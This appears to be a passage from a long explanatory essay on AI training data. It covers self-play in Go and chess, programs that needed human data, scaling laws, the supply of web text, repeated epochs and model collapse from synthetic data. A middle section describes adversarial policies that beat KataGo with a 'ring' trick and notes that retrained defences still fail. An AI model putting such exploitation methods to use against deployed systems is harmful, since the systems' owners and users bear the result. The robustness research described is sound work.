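DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go, a scoring method, the grid layout of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board does not change the game. AlphaZero did not use this symmetry. People also designed the networks and tuned the search, but none of these inputs specified which moves to play.

The rest came from computation. If a game lasts 200 moves, AlphaGo Zero ran about 1.6 trillion simulations in its three days of training. It played 4.9 million games in that time, while a person who played five games a day for 60 years would finish about 110,000. AlphaZero's training times of a few hours are misleading on their own, because 5,000 specialised chips were generating the games.

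Much of what the programs found was already familiar to people. AlphaGo Zero played standard corner sequences that professionals had worked out over centuries, and AlphaZero found all 12 of the most popular human chess openings. Since the programs had never seen a human game, this is good evidence that these patterns follow from the rules rather than just from human habit. AlphaGo Zero learned "ladders" late in its training, although human beginners learn these long zigzag chases early. It also eventually favored corner variations that professionals had not known.

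All of this is derived structure, because the rules of Go already determine the best move in every position. But people had known the rules for more than two thousand years without finding those variations.

### Teaching grandmasters

Lee Sedol writes in *8 years later* (2024) that Go players around the world have used AlphaGo to look for new moves and strategies. This suggests that people can learn from its moves, although a strong move might depend on so much calculation that people could only memorise it.

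In a 2025 study in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that separated the line of play its search preferred from inferior lines. They kept a pattern as a "concept" only if examples of it helped another network choose better moves and it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

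All four grandmasters did better on the second set of puzzles, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. With so few players, and only a dozen or so puzzles at each stage, practice and luck could explain part of the gain. Still, the grandmasters already knew most of what humans know about chess, and they had only moves to study, with no explanation in words. The result is modest evidence that some of AlphaZero's knowledge was new to experts and that they could learn it.

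### Games that needed human data

Go has three advantages that most scientific problems lack. Its rules are exact, so a simulated game is as good as a real one. Simulating a game takes little compute. The rules also determine the winner, so nobody has to judge the outcome. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, writes that move 37 signalled that the techniques were ready for real scientific problems, but a move in Go can't establish that. Tesauro pointed out in 1995 that a program learning to trade might have only a fixed record of past prices, while a backgammon program could generate as many games as it liked. *If Anyone Builds It* also concedes that working out Go from scratch is much easier than working out physics or engineering.

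DeepMind's MuZero, introduced in 2019, learned its own model of how a game unfolds and searched with that model instead of the rules. It still needed a real simulator to play in, which enforced the rules and provided the score.

Other games were harder even with a perfect simulator. In StarCraft II, a video game of economic planning and war, players see only part of the map and take thousands of actions before anyone wins. Random play almost never produces a coherent strategy, so the final result has little to reinforce. DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) therefore began by imitating 971,000 human games, and it kept using human strategies in later training. It then played against a league of other versions of itself, some trained specifically to find the main players' weaknesses. AlphaStar ended above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players, but it was far weaker when trained without the human data.

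In Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances, success depends on what the other players expect, and programs that learn only from each other can develop conventions that nobody else shares. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, by contrast, a sound strategy holds up against any opponent. In 2021, Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook trained a program from scratch for the version of Diplomacy without negotiation. It was superhuman in a two-player variant, but in the full game it did poorly among programs that had learned from human play. Cicero, which the same company (by then renamed Meta) presented in 2022, learned from human games and messages, and finished in the top tenth of players who had played more than one game in an online league. The rules of Diplomacy do not determine how people negotiate, so that knowledge had to come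 from outside the game.

### A ring of stones

Even in Go, self-play left gaps that an opponent could exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022, Tony Wang and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo, a very strong program that had learned mainly from self-play. The attacker did not play Go well in general, but it won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

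In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker's most effective trick is to let KataGo surround some of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a closed loop, and then slowly surround the loop from outside. KataGo treats the loop as safe until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, also learned the trick and used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top program based on KataGo, without help from a computer during play.

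This is close to what Tesauro had feared. Self-play rarely produces such rings, and when both sides misjudge them in the same way, neither exploits the other's mistake. Playing an equal opponent keeps the result of each game informative, but only about the positions the two players reach. The attacker also had no facts from outside the game, but it found more derived structure by playing against a different kind of opponent.

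KataGo's developers added hand-built examples of the missing ring positions to its training. Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo to resist them. The other replaced KataGo's usual network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers won 91 per cent of games against the version trained on hand-built examples, 81 per cent against the version trained repeatedly against attackers, and 78 per cent against the vision transformer. Most of the reliable new attacks were again variations on the ring.

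## Human text as the main source, and how much is left, from 2018

Outside games, a program that starts from random behaviour usually has no simulator to practise in and no reliable way to score its attempts at a diagnosis, a contract or a joke. From 2018, developers avoided this problem by training networks to predict text that people had already written. In June of that year, OpenAI released its first GPT model, which learned from about 7,000 unpublished books. After a little further training on each task, it beat earlier systems on nine of twelve language tests. GPT-3 followed in 2020, and Frank (2023) puts its training set at 500 billion tokens.

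### Why text prediction overtook learning from scratch

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, had predicted something like this in a 2016 lecture. If intelligence is a cake, he said, the bulk of it is learning to predict the world without human labels, the icing is learning from labelled examples, and the cherry is reinforcement learning. He was comparing how much feedback each kind of learning provides. He estimated that a reward supplies a few bits once in a while, a label supplies 10 to 10,000 bits, and predicting the next frames of a video supplies millions of bits per example.

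Text supplies far fewer bits per example than video, but every token comes with a complete correct answer. Suppose a model reads "The capital of Australia is" and gives "Sydney" a probability of 60 per cent and "Canberra" 20 per cent. The text continues with "Canberra", which carries 2.3 bits for this model. Training then makes "Canberra" more likely and "Sydney" less likely. A model that learned only from rewards would usually guess "Sydney" and find out that it was wrong, but not what the right answer was. It would also have to stumble on a good answer before it could learn from one, which was the obstacle in StarCraft.

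The same task also covers every subject that people write about, so nobody has to design a separate game or scoring rule for each one. A model has to multiply to predict what follows "89 × 97 =", and working out who committed the crime helps it predict the culprit's name in the last chapter of a detective story.

Most importantly, text records what people have already learned from observation, experiment and argument. A drug trial may take five years and thousands of patients, but its finding that the drug worked no better than a placebo fits in a few dozen tokens. Self-play could rediscover Go's corner sequences because they follow from the rules, but it could not recover the trial's result, which is outside information. Text also contains a great deal of derived structure, such as proofs and computer programs, that took people years to work out.

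### What a large model has left to learn

Researchers measure a text predictor by its loss, the average of log(1/p) over the tokens of some text that it did not train on, where p is the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted the results with a formula that became known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model they built with it:

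L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) explains the three terms. A/N^α is the loss from using a model too small to represent all the patterns in language, and B/D^β is the loss from training on too little text. E is the loss that remains however large the model and the training set become, because the next word is rarely fully determined by the words before it.

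The constants that Hoffmann's team published in 2022 were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours of the dots in one of the original figures and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had made the published constants less accurate. Their corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. These values imply that a fixed amount of computing is best used with about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann's team used. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also finds the original guidance robust.

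Chinchilla itself has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, its loss should be

1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974.

By convention these figures use natural logarithms. Dividing by 0.693 converts them to bits:

2.62 + 0.12 + 0.11 = 2.85 bits per token.

A model that assigned equal probability to all 32,000 tokens in Chinchilla's vocabulary would have a loss of 15 bits per token. Training has removed about 12 of those bits. A larger model trained on more text could in principle remove 0.23 of the remaining 2.85 bits, but the other 2.62 are irreducible.

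An average loss of 0.23 bits per token can include large losses on a few hard tokens, because most tokens are easy. A model that fails to predict the key step of a proof may lose ten bits there and almost nothing elsewhere. Over a page of 1,000 tokens, the average adds up to about 230 bits, enough for many such failures. To reduce them by halving the data term, from 0.11 to about 0.05 bits, a developer needs 6.7 times as much text.

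The division between learnable and irreducible information is also less certain than the total. Hoffmann's original constants give a total of 2.77 bits, close to the corrected figure, but with 2.44 bits irreducible and 0.33 learnable. Nobody can observe the irreducible part directly, because it describes an infinitely large model trained on infinite text. The formula may also be too simple. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law in which model size and data interact, and this law predicts results in the Farseer set of training runs more accurately than the Chinchilla form.

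The irreducible part of the loss can include valuable information. A writer's choice between "big" and "large" and a melting point that someone measured last week are both hard to predict, so both add to the loss in the same way, even though only the melting point is worth remembering.

### What a four-year-old sees

LeCun has since become the best-known critic of training on text. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) reproduces an early version of his calculation comparing a child's visual input with a language model's training text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If each of the two million nerve fibres from her eyes carries ten bytes per second, she has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes. A large language model trains on about 10¹³ tokens, which LeCun counts as roughly 10¹³ bytes. He considers this nearly all the good public text on the internet. He concludes that the child has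 seen 50 times more data, and that text is too scarce and too slow a channel for learning how the world works.

The size of the gap depends heavily on how much data the optic nerves are assumed to carry per second. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports a later version of the comparison, in which the child's vision and the text of the internet each come to about 10¹⁴ bytes. Other common estimates, between one and ten megabits per second, would give the child between 7 × 10¹² and 7 × 10¹³ bytes, and the lower figure is smaller than the language model's training text.

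A comparison of language alone is harder to dispute. According to Frank, a five-year-old has heard at most about 60 million words, while Chinchilla trained on about a trillion tokens, more than 10,000 times as much. Yet the child can hold a conversation, so learning a language does not require a trillion tokens of it. She also has her senses, people who respond to her and a brain whose basic design she inherited, and the comparison doesn't show which of these makes up the difference.

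Text also leaves things out. A potter can't fully describe how hard to press the clay, and people seldom write down what everyone can see. Scientists publish the experiment that worked more often than the ones that failed. Even when the whole subject is on paper, the thinking that led to a result may be missing. A person who factors 8,633 by trying primes in order will reject 23 of them before reaching 89, but a textbook is likely to print only "8,633 = 89 × 97". A model that predicts this line has to produce the 89 at once, which is not how people found such factors. Some text records mistakes and corrections, such as software revision histories and long arguments on internet forums, but finished work is much more common.

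Defenders of text reply that a count of raw bytes doesn't measure how much there is to learn. In the LessWrong discussion *Data and tokens a 30 year old human trains on*, one participant points out that most visual data never gets from the retina to the optic nerve, and that looking at a bedroom wall again teaches a person almost nothing. Uncompressed films of a blank wall and of television static can take up the same number of bytes, but there is almost nothing to learn from either, because the wall is perfectly predictable and the static is perfectly unpredictable. People blind from birth also come to understand the physical world, although they miss nearly all the bytes in LeCun's calculation.

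LeCun answers that this type of learning needs redundancy, because a learner can predict one part of a scene from another only if the parts are related. That is true, and thousands of hours of falling cups would teach a model something about gravity that no one bothers to write down. But after the first few thousand cups, more of them add little, while the byte count keeps rising at the same rate. LeCun's own proposal, JEPA, also partly supports the objection. A model that tries to predict every pixel of a video produces a blurry average, because most of the detail is unpredictable, so JEPA predicts an abstract summary of the scene and discards the rest. The amount of data that matters is then the amount in the summaries, which nobody has counted.

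Text has already been through a similar process. A person who writes "the cup fell and broke" records the event and leaves out most of the visual detail. Text therefore contains an unusual amount per byte of what people thought worth saying, but little of what they took for granted. Developers have mostly started from text because it takes little computation to process, and many now add images and video.

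### Estimating the supply

People write at a limited speed, while the largest training sets have more than doubled in size every year. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026 and lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050. A June 2024 revision took account of evidence that carefully filtered web pages can train models better than hand-picked collections do, and that models can benefit from training on the same text several times.

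The revised method starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. An average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about four bytes, so the index holds around 440 trillion tokens. Accounting for the uncertainty in each figure raises the estimate to 510 trillion, with a 95 per cent range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues judged from filtering experiments that 10 to 40 per cent of this text is good enough to use. They then multiplied by three to five to allow for training on the same text more than once. Taking 20 per cent of 510 trillion and multiplying by four gives roughly 400 trillion tokens.

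Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of human text at around 300 trillion "effective" tokens, and Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If repetition accounts for a factor of four, only about 75 trillion of those tokens would be distinct text.

The largest training set with a published size was then that of Meta's Llama 3, at 15 trillion tokens, and training sets had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2010. At that rate, a training set would reach 300 trillion tokens in about three and a half years. Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a second projection, in which growth slows as computing power becomes harder to add. They expect the stock to be used up between 2026 and 2032, with a median date of 2028. It would run out about a year earlier if developers "overtrain", which means training a smaller model on more text than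 the recommended 20-to-1 ratio, because small models are cheaper to run.

They also considered other sources of data. Closed social networks and private messages might each hold about 1,000 trillion tokens, but this would delay the date by only a year and a half, and using them would gravely violate privacy. They estimated the world's images at the equivalent of 300 trillion tokens and its video at 1,350 trillion, which they considered too little to prevent a shortage. Paying people to write more would not help much either. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

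Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, drew wide attention to the shortage at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more," he said, according to a press report reproduced in Low (2024). He compared the internet's text to fossil fuel, though The Decoder notes that people can copy files but not oil. Training on a text also doesn't use it up, so the analogy fits only the supply of text that a model has not yet been trained on. Sutskever expected the limit to end pretraining in its familiar form, but he thought existing data could still take AI further.

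### Larger training sets, scanned books and hired experts

At least some developers kept enlarging their training sets. Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models in April 2025, which is 2.4 times the size of Llama 3's training set a year earlier and exactly on Epoch AI's trend. Besides human text from the web, that total includes text that Alibaba used one model to extract from PDF documents and material that it used other models to write. Meta reported more than 30 trillion tokens for Llama 4, including images and video. Other strong models used far fewer tokens, with DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion. Some of the best-known developers publish no figure, including OpenAI for GPT-4 and Google for Gemini Ultra.

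These sizes are well below 75 trillion distinct tokens, so they neither confirm nor refute the forecast. The forecast has changed little. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter* cites the same range, 2026 to 2032, from Stanford University's annual survey, the AI Index Report 2026. Some kinds of data are running short sooner. Lovelace and colleagues point out that collections of mathematics, code and text in less widely used languages are often orders of magnitude smaller than what developers have the computing power to train on.

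Books are one way to get more good text, though they are attractive more for their quality than their quantity. Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. In June 2025 a US federal judge ruled that training on these copies was lawful, but he did not excuse the company's library of pirated books. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle the claims over the pirated books. At about 150,000 tokens each, a million books hold only 0.15 trillion tokens, and even the 130 million titles that Google counted in 2010 would come to about 20 trillion.

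Developers also pay experts to write down what published text omits, such as how a doctor reasons through a difficult case or what separates a good legal memo from a bad one. Mercor, a company that recruits such experts, said in October 2025 that it paid them more than $1.5 million a day at an average of about $85 an hour, or roughly 18,000 hours a day. If the experts wrote 1,000 words in each of those hours, they would produce about eight billion tokens a year, less than a thousandth of Llama 3's training set. They also spend much of their time on tests and marking schemes, so the actual output is smaller. At these prices, paid work can fill specific gaps in the text available on the web but can't replace it.

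### Reading the same text again

If new text is scarce, a developer can train for several epochs, which are complete passes through the same text. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, fitted a formula for how much this helps. They replaced D in the scaling law with an effective amount of data,

D_eff = U · (1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))),

where U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of extra epochs after the first, and R* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. Four epochs (R = 3) are then worth 3.7 times the distinct text, nearly as much as four times the fresh text. Forty epochs are worth 14.9 times, and no number of epochs is worth more than 16. They also found that mixing in computer code could stretch the supply of text by a further factor of two.

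In this formula, rereading the same text can become useless but never harmful. In practice, a model that sees the same sentences too often can overfit, meaning that it starts to memorise them instead of learning patterns that hold for other text, and its predictions on new text get worse. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that Muennighoff and colleagues removed most of the overfitted runs before fitting their formula.

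Lovelace and colleagues therefore added a penalty for repetition to the Chinchilla law. In its simplest form the penalty is P · R · N/U, so it grows with the number of extra epochs and the number of parameters per distinct token. They compared three laws by training the model that each predicted would be best for the same 500 million tokens and the same amount of computing. The plain Chinchilla law, which treats repeated text as new, predicted 700 million parameters and ten epochs. The formula of Muennighoff and colleagues predicted 950 million parameters and seven epochs, and the law with the penalty predicted 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. The losses were 4.35, 4.27 and 4.15 bits per token, respectively, so the largest model, trained with the least repetition, did best.

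The most detailed measurements come from Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*. They trained models once on various amounts of fresh text, then looked up how much fresh text would have given the same loss as a repeated run. Suppose a model reads a billion tokens four times and ends up as good as one that has read 3.4 billion fresh tokens. The three billion repeated tokens have done the work of 2.4 billion fresh ones, so each is worth 0.8 of a fresh token. In their main set of experiments, tokens in a second epoch were worth between 0.87 and 1.02. The average value of repeated tokens fell to one half after about

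2.7 · (D/N)^0.24

epochs, where D/N is the total number of training tokens per parameter, repeats included. This comes to about five epochs at the usual ratio of 20 and about ten at a ratio of 300.

These results can be used to check Epoch AI's estimate of the supply. At five epochs, the four extra passes are worth half as much as fresh text on average, so the corpus is equivalent to 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times its size in fresh text. At ten epochs, the figure is 5.5. Villalobos and colleagues had assumed a factor of three to five, which looks reasonable, although Chai and Xiong's largest model had only two billion parameters.

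The useful number of epochs also depends on the size of the model. With the data fixed at a billion tokens, the best number fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with two billion. Repeating one part of the corpus several times before moving on to the next gave a loss up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than spreading the repeats out.

### Fixed text and unlimited computing

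Chai and Xiong used the same training method throughout, so the limits they found apply to that method. Kim and colleagues asked how far a better method could go if text were fixed and computing were unlimited. They note that each year the supply of web text grows by about 3 per cent, while the computing that developers use for pretraining grows fourfold.

They first trained models on 200 million tokens with a standard method, and found that adding either epochs or parameters eventually raised the loss. They fixed this with much stronger weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. A parameter then stays large only if the data keep pushing it up, so it is harder for the model to memorise details that appear in only a few sentences. For their largest models, the best setting was about 30 times the usual one. With it, the loss kept falling as they added parameters,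 up to the largest model they tried. Lovelace and colleagues similarly found that weight decay at ten times the usual strength reduced their overfitting penalty by about 70 per cent.

Kim and colleagues also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Each model starts from different random parameters, and one explanation of the benefit is that each learns different patterns from the text. As they added models of 300 million parameters, the loss approached a lower limit than it did when they enlarged a single model. They also trained a single model of 300 million parameters on a mix of the original text and text generated by an ensemble of eight models. It kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's advantage.

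In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the next token both from the normal text and from a copy with random tokens hidden, so that the models could not rely on recognising a sentence from a few distinctive words. Q Labs claims the largest gain in *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), using an ensemble of ten models.

The gain in the table below is the factor by which the comparison method would need to increase its text to reach the same loss.

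| Source | Method | Distinct tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | One model with 1.4 billion parameters, strong weight decay | 200 million | 2.09 |
| Kim and colleagues | Five such models averaged | 200 million | 3.75 |
| Kim and colleagues | Unlimited number and size of models (extrapolated) | 200 million | 5.17 |
| Xu and colleagues | Hidden tokens, added to strong weight decay | 200–400 million | about 1.3 |
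| Q Labs | Ten models with 1.8 billion parameters each, averaged | 100 million | 10 |

These factors can't be multiplied together, because the comparison methods differ. Xu and colleagues started from a method that already had strong weight decay, which helps explain why their gain looks small. They also show that a weak comparison can make a method look better than it is. Earlier researchers had reported that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, make better use of scarce data than ordinary models that predict the next token. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 at the usual weight decay, against 3.88 for the ordinary model. With strong weight decay for both, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was slightly lower, at 3.42.

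The 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency reported by Kim and colleagues also calls for caution. They gave an existing model further training on four billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, slightly more than the 39.2 per cent of a single model trained on 73 billion tokens of the same collection. However, more than half of the improvement over the default method came from smaller batches and repeated passes over the text, before any ensembling, and the model trained on 73 billion tokens used neither. Running eight models also takes eight times as much computation as running one.

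None of these methods adds outside information to the text. The gains come from using more computation to extract structure that a single pass leaves behind, which the data processing inequality allows. (*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs (2026)* reports further gains of 1.48 to 1.80 times from rewritten text, but there an outside model did the rewriting, and it had learned from other data.)

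It is not known whether the gains would hold at full scale. Kim and colleagues found roughly constant gains in tests with up to 1.6 billion distinct tokens, but the largest disclosed training sets are about 20,000 times bigger. Even if the fivefold gain held for those, at the historical growth rate of 2.4 times a year it would postpone a shortage by less than two years, and a tenfold gain by about two years and eight months.

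## Training on text that models wrote, from 2023

Developers who run short of human text can train on text from language models, which write much faster and more cheaply than people. But a model's text comes from what the model has already learned, and training on it could lose information instead of adding any. Developers may also train on such text unintentionally, because people publish it on the web pages that developers collect. In 2023 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues named the danger model collapse, in which models that train repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose rare cases first and then accuracy. Yet some developers have trained better models by adding synthetic data, meaning data that a program or model produced.

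### Copying a bell curve

The simplest model that can collapse is a Gaussian, or bell curve. It has only two parameters, the mean and the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Take the heights of n people and fit a curve to them by computing their mean and variance. Then draw n new heights at random from the curve, discard the old ones, fit a new curve to the new heights, and repeat.

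The spread of heights tends to shrink, and very tall and very short people disappear first. The people in a sample are closer on average to the sample's mean than to the true mean, so distances measured from the sample's mean are slightly too small. For a sample of n people, the fitted variance is on average 1 − 1/n of the true variance, and after k rounds the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)^k of the original. With n = 100, that is about 37 per cent after 100 rounds and less than 1 per cent after 500.

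Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which makes the variance right on average. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) that the curve collapses anyway. If the variance rises by 10 per cent in one round and falls by 10 per cent in the next, it ends at 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 times its starting value, so errors that cancel on average still shrink it. With n = 100, a typical run keeps about 36 per cent of its variance after 100 rounds, even with the correction. The average across runs doesn't fall because a few runs end with very large variances.

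Collapse takes roughly n rounds, where n is the sample size, so it is slow when the samples are large. Suresh and colleagues found a similar pattern for individual words. Suppose a program counts how often each word appears in a text, writes a new text of the same length by drawing words at those frequencies, and repeats. A word that appeared λ times in the original has a chance of at least 1 − e^(−λ/k) of still appearing after k rounds. A word that appeared 1,000 times is almost certain to survive 100 rounds, while a word that appeared once has at most about a 3 per cent chance of surviving that long. In a training set of trillions of tokens, common knowledge should therefore last for many rounds, but a fact from a single web page would probably disappear much sooner.

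### Nine generations of a language model

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, list two sources of error in real models besides the limited size of the sample. The model may be too simple to represent its data, and the training method may miss the best fit. To see the combined effect, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. The tuned model read each block of 64 tokens and wrote the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, continued for nine generations, and ran the experiment five times.

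Shumailov and colleagues measured each model's perplexity on real articles. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits per token, so a perplexity of 34 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real articles had reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations saw no human text, the researchers report a loss of performance "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This could mean that perplexity rose to 28 or that it rose by up to 28 points, but on either reading it stayed far below that of the untuned model. When each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original articles, performance fell only slightly, although these models trained for ten epochs instead of five.

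The later models' writing became more predictable, but it also included passages that the first model would almost never have written. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Repetition was a symptom of the decline, not its cause, since perplexity doubled when the experimenters penalised repeated phrases.

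The models wrote with beam search, which probably made the collapse faster. Beam search keeps the most probable of several continuations instead of drawing tokens at random. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *ForTIFAI*, note that with this method even a perfect model would produce too much common text and too little rare text. The bell curve in the earlier example had no such bias.

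### Keeping the human data

Few developers would discard all their human text and train only on the last model's output. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore studied what happens when each generation's output is added to the existing data instead of replacing it. They proved that, for a simple statistical model, the error then stays below a fixed limit.

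The heights example shows why. Suppose the variance is known and the program only has to estimate the mean. The first sample of n heights gives an estimate with some expected squared error, which we can call one unit. If each new sample replaces the last, each round adds another unit, so the error after k rounds is k units. If the samples accumulate instead, the k-th one makes up 1/k of the data, so its random error moves the overall mean by 1/k as much and adds 1/k² units to the squared error. The total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which stays below 1.65 units however many rounds there are.

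*Collapse or Thrive* confirms this pattern across several kinds of model. Replacing the data led to collapse every time, while accumulating it kept the models stable even as the share of real data fell towards zero. But accumulation means each generation trains on more data than the last. When each generation could use only a fixed-size subset of the accumulated data, performance slowly got worse.

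A model can remain stable without improving. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues raised a related objection in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024). According to a summary by Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues, as little as 1 per cent of synthetic data can cause collapse, and neither a larger model nor a larger dataset reliably prevents it. "Collapse" here means that adding data no longer improves the model. Suppose 1 per cent of the heights come from a curve whose mean is wrong by half a standard deviation. The overall mean is then wrong by 0.005 standard deviations, however many heights there are. With 40,000 heights, the random error is also 0.005 standard deviations, so collecting many more improves the estimate only a little.

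The two results are compatible, because an error can stay below a limit and also stop falling. Dohmatob's result is more worrying for a developer who expects to keep improving models by adding web text. But it depends on the synthetic data having a consistent, uncorrected error, so it applies less to text that developers have checked or written with a better model.

In May 2026, King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) reported that a single data point from the outside world might be enough to prevent collapse in every case. A calculation with the bell curve shows that a model could avoid collapse this way and still be inaccurate. If every round's sample contains one newly measured height and n − 1 heights from the previous curve, and the program uses the corrected variance, the spread never shrinks to zero. But in the long run the fitted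 mean is typically wrong by a full standard deviation of the true heights, whatever n is, which makes it only as accurate as an estimate based on measuring one person.

### Ignoring the easy tokens

In *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, Parker (2026) reported in September on a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence*. Its method, truncated cross-entropy, is said to let models tolerate 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they collapse. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues had described the method a year earlier. Because a model usually gives higher probabilities to text it wrote than to text it has not seen, the method ignores, during training, any token to which the model already gives a probability above a threshold, such as 0.9.

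The experimenters tested the new method on two models with about a billion parameters each. At each of six stages, the current model rewrote all the earlier data and the experimenters added a new batch of human text, so the human share fell from 100 per cent to about a sixth. The figure of 2.3 compares how many generations passed before one model's accuracy fell below 75 per cent on one test, which measured whether it still preferred true statements from the first batch to false ones. This happened between the first and second generations with ordinary training, and after three generations with the new method. The paper's conclusion, however, gives the improvement as 1.7 times.

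Results on other tests suggest that much of the new method's benefit is unrelated to collapse. On a mix of Wikipedia, common-sense and mathematics data, the method raised one model's average score by 1.8 points when humans had written all the training data and by 2.6 points after five rounds of rewriting. On Wikipedia alone, the gains were 1.9 and 1.7 points.

The method adds a bias in the opposite direction. In a bell-curve simulation, ignoring the values nearest the centre widens the next curve, which offsets the shrinkage. A threshold of 0.85 delayed collapse considerably, but at 0.80 the spread could grow without limit.

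### Rewriting web pages

In all these experiments, a model had to reproduce its training data from what it had learned. Developers get better results when they give the model a document to rewrite. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Pratyush Maini and colleagues had a model with seven billion parameters rewrite web pages in several styles, including a Wikipedia style and a question-and-answer format. New models trained on equal parts of original and rewritten text learned about three times as fast as models trained on the original pages alone.

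Several things could explain the gain. The rewriting model may have added information. If a page says "two years after the Second World War ended" and the rewritten version says "1947", the model supplied the year the war ended from its own training and did the sum. If both versions give 1931 as the year a bridge opened, the date came from the source. The model may also have filtered the page by dropping menus and advertisements, or put the facts in a form that is easier to learn from.

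Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li isolated the last of these effects in 2023 with biographies of invented people. They first trained a model on one biography per person, then taught it to answer questions about some of the people and tested it on the others. It answered only about 10 per cent of the questions correctly, although it had memorised the biographies. When training included several versions of each biography, with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose above 90 per cent. The extra versions contained no new facts, since no teacher could have known anything about invented people, but they made the existing facts usable in more than one context.

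Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, made a similar comparison with real text in 2025. A model trained ten times on the original text scored 23.8 per cent on a test of short factual questions. One trained ten times on a single rewritten version scored 27.4 per cent, and one trained once on each of ten rewritten versions scored 28.9 per cent. Each model was trained for ten passes, so most of the gain came from rewriting the text and a smaller part from the variety of versions. Some of the gain could still have come from the rewriting model's own knowledge.

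The largest controlled comparison is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), for which Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models. Training only on text that models had rewritten was no better than training on ordinary web text. But when the total amount of data was large, models trained on one third rewritten and two thirds ordinary text reached the same loss five to ten times as fast. The best share of rewritten text settled at around 30 per cent. Using a model with more than about eight billion parameters to do the rewriting did not necessarily produce better training data, which is evidence against the idea that the gain comes mainly from a stronger teacher's knowledge.

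Kang and colleagues also tested textbook-style passages, which a model writes from its knowledge instead of from a source page. Models trained only on these did notably worse on many kinds of text, and mixtures containing them showed signs of the collapse predicted in theoretical work. Training on rewritten pages showed no such signs at the sizes tested, probably because each rewritten page brings in facts and rare cases from its source, while the textbook passages contain only what the model that wrote them learned in training.

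### Expanding a small corpus

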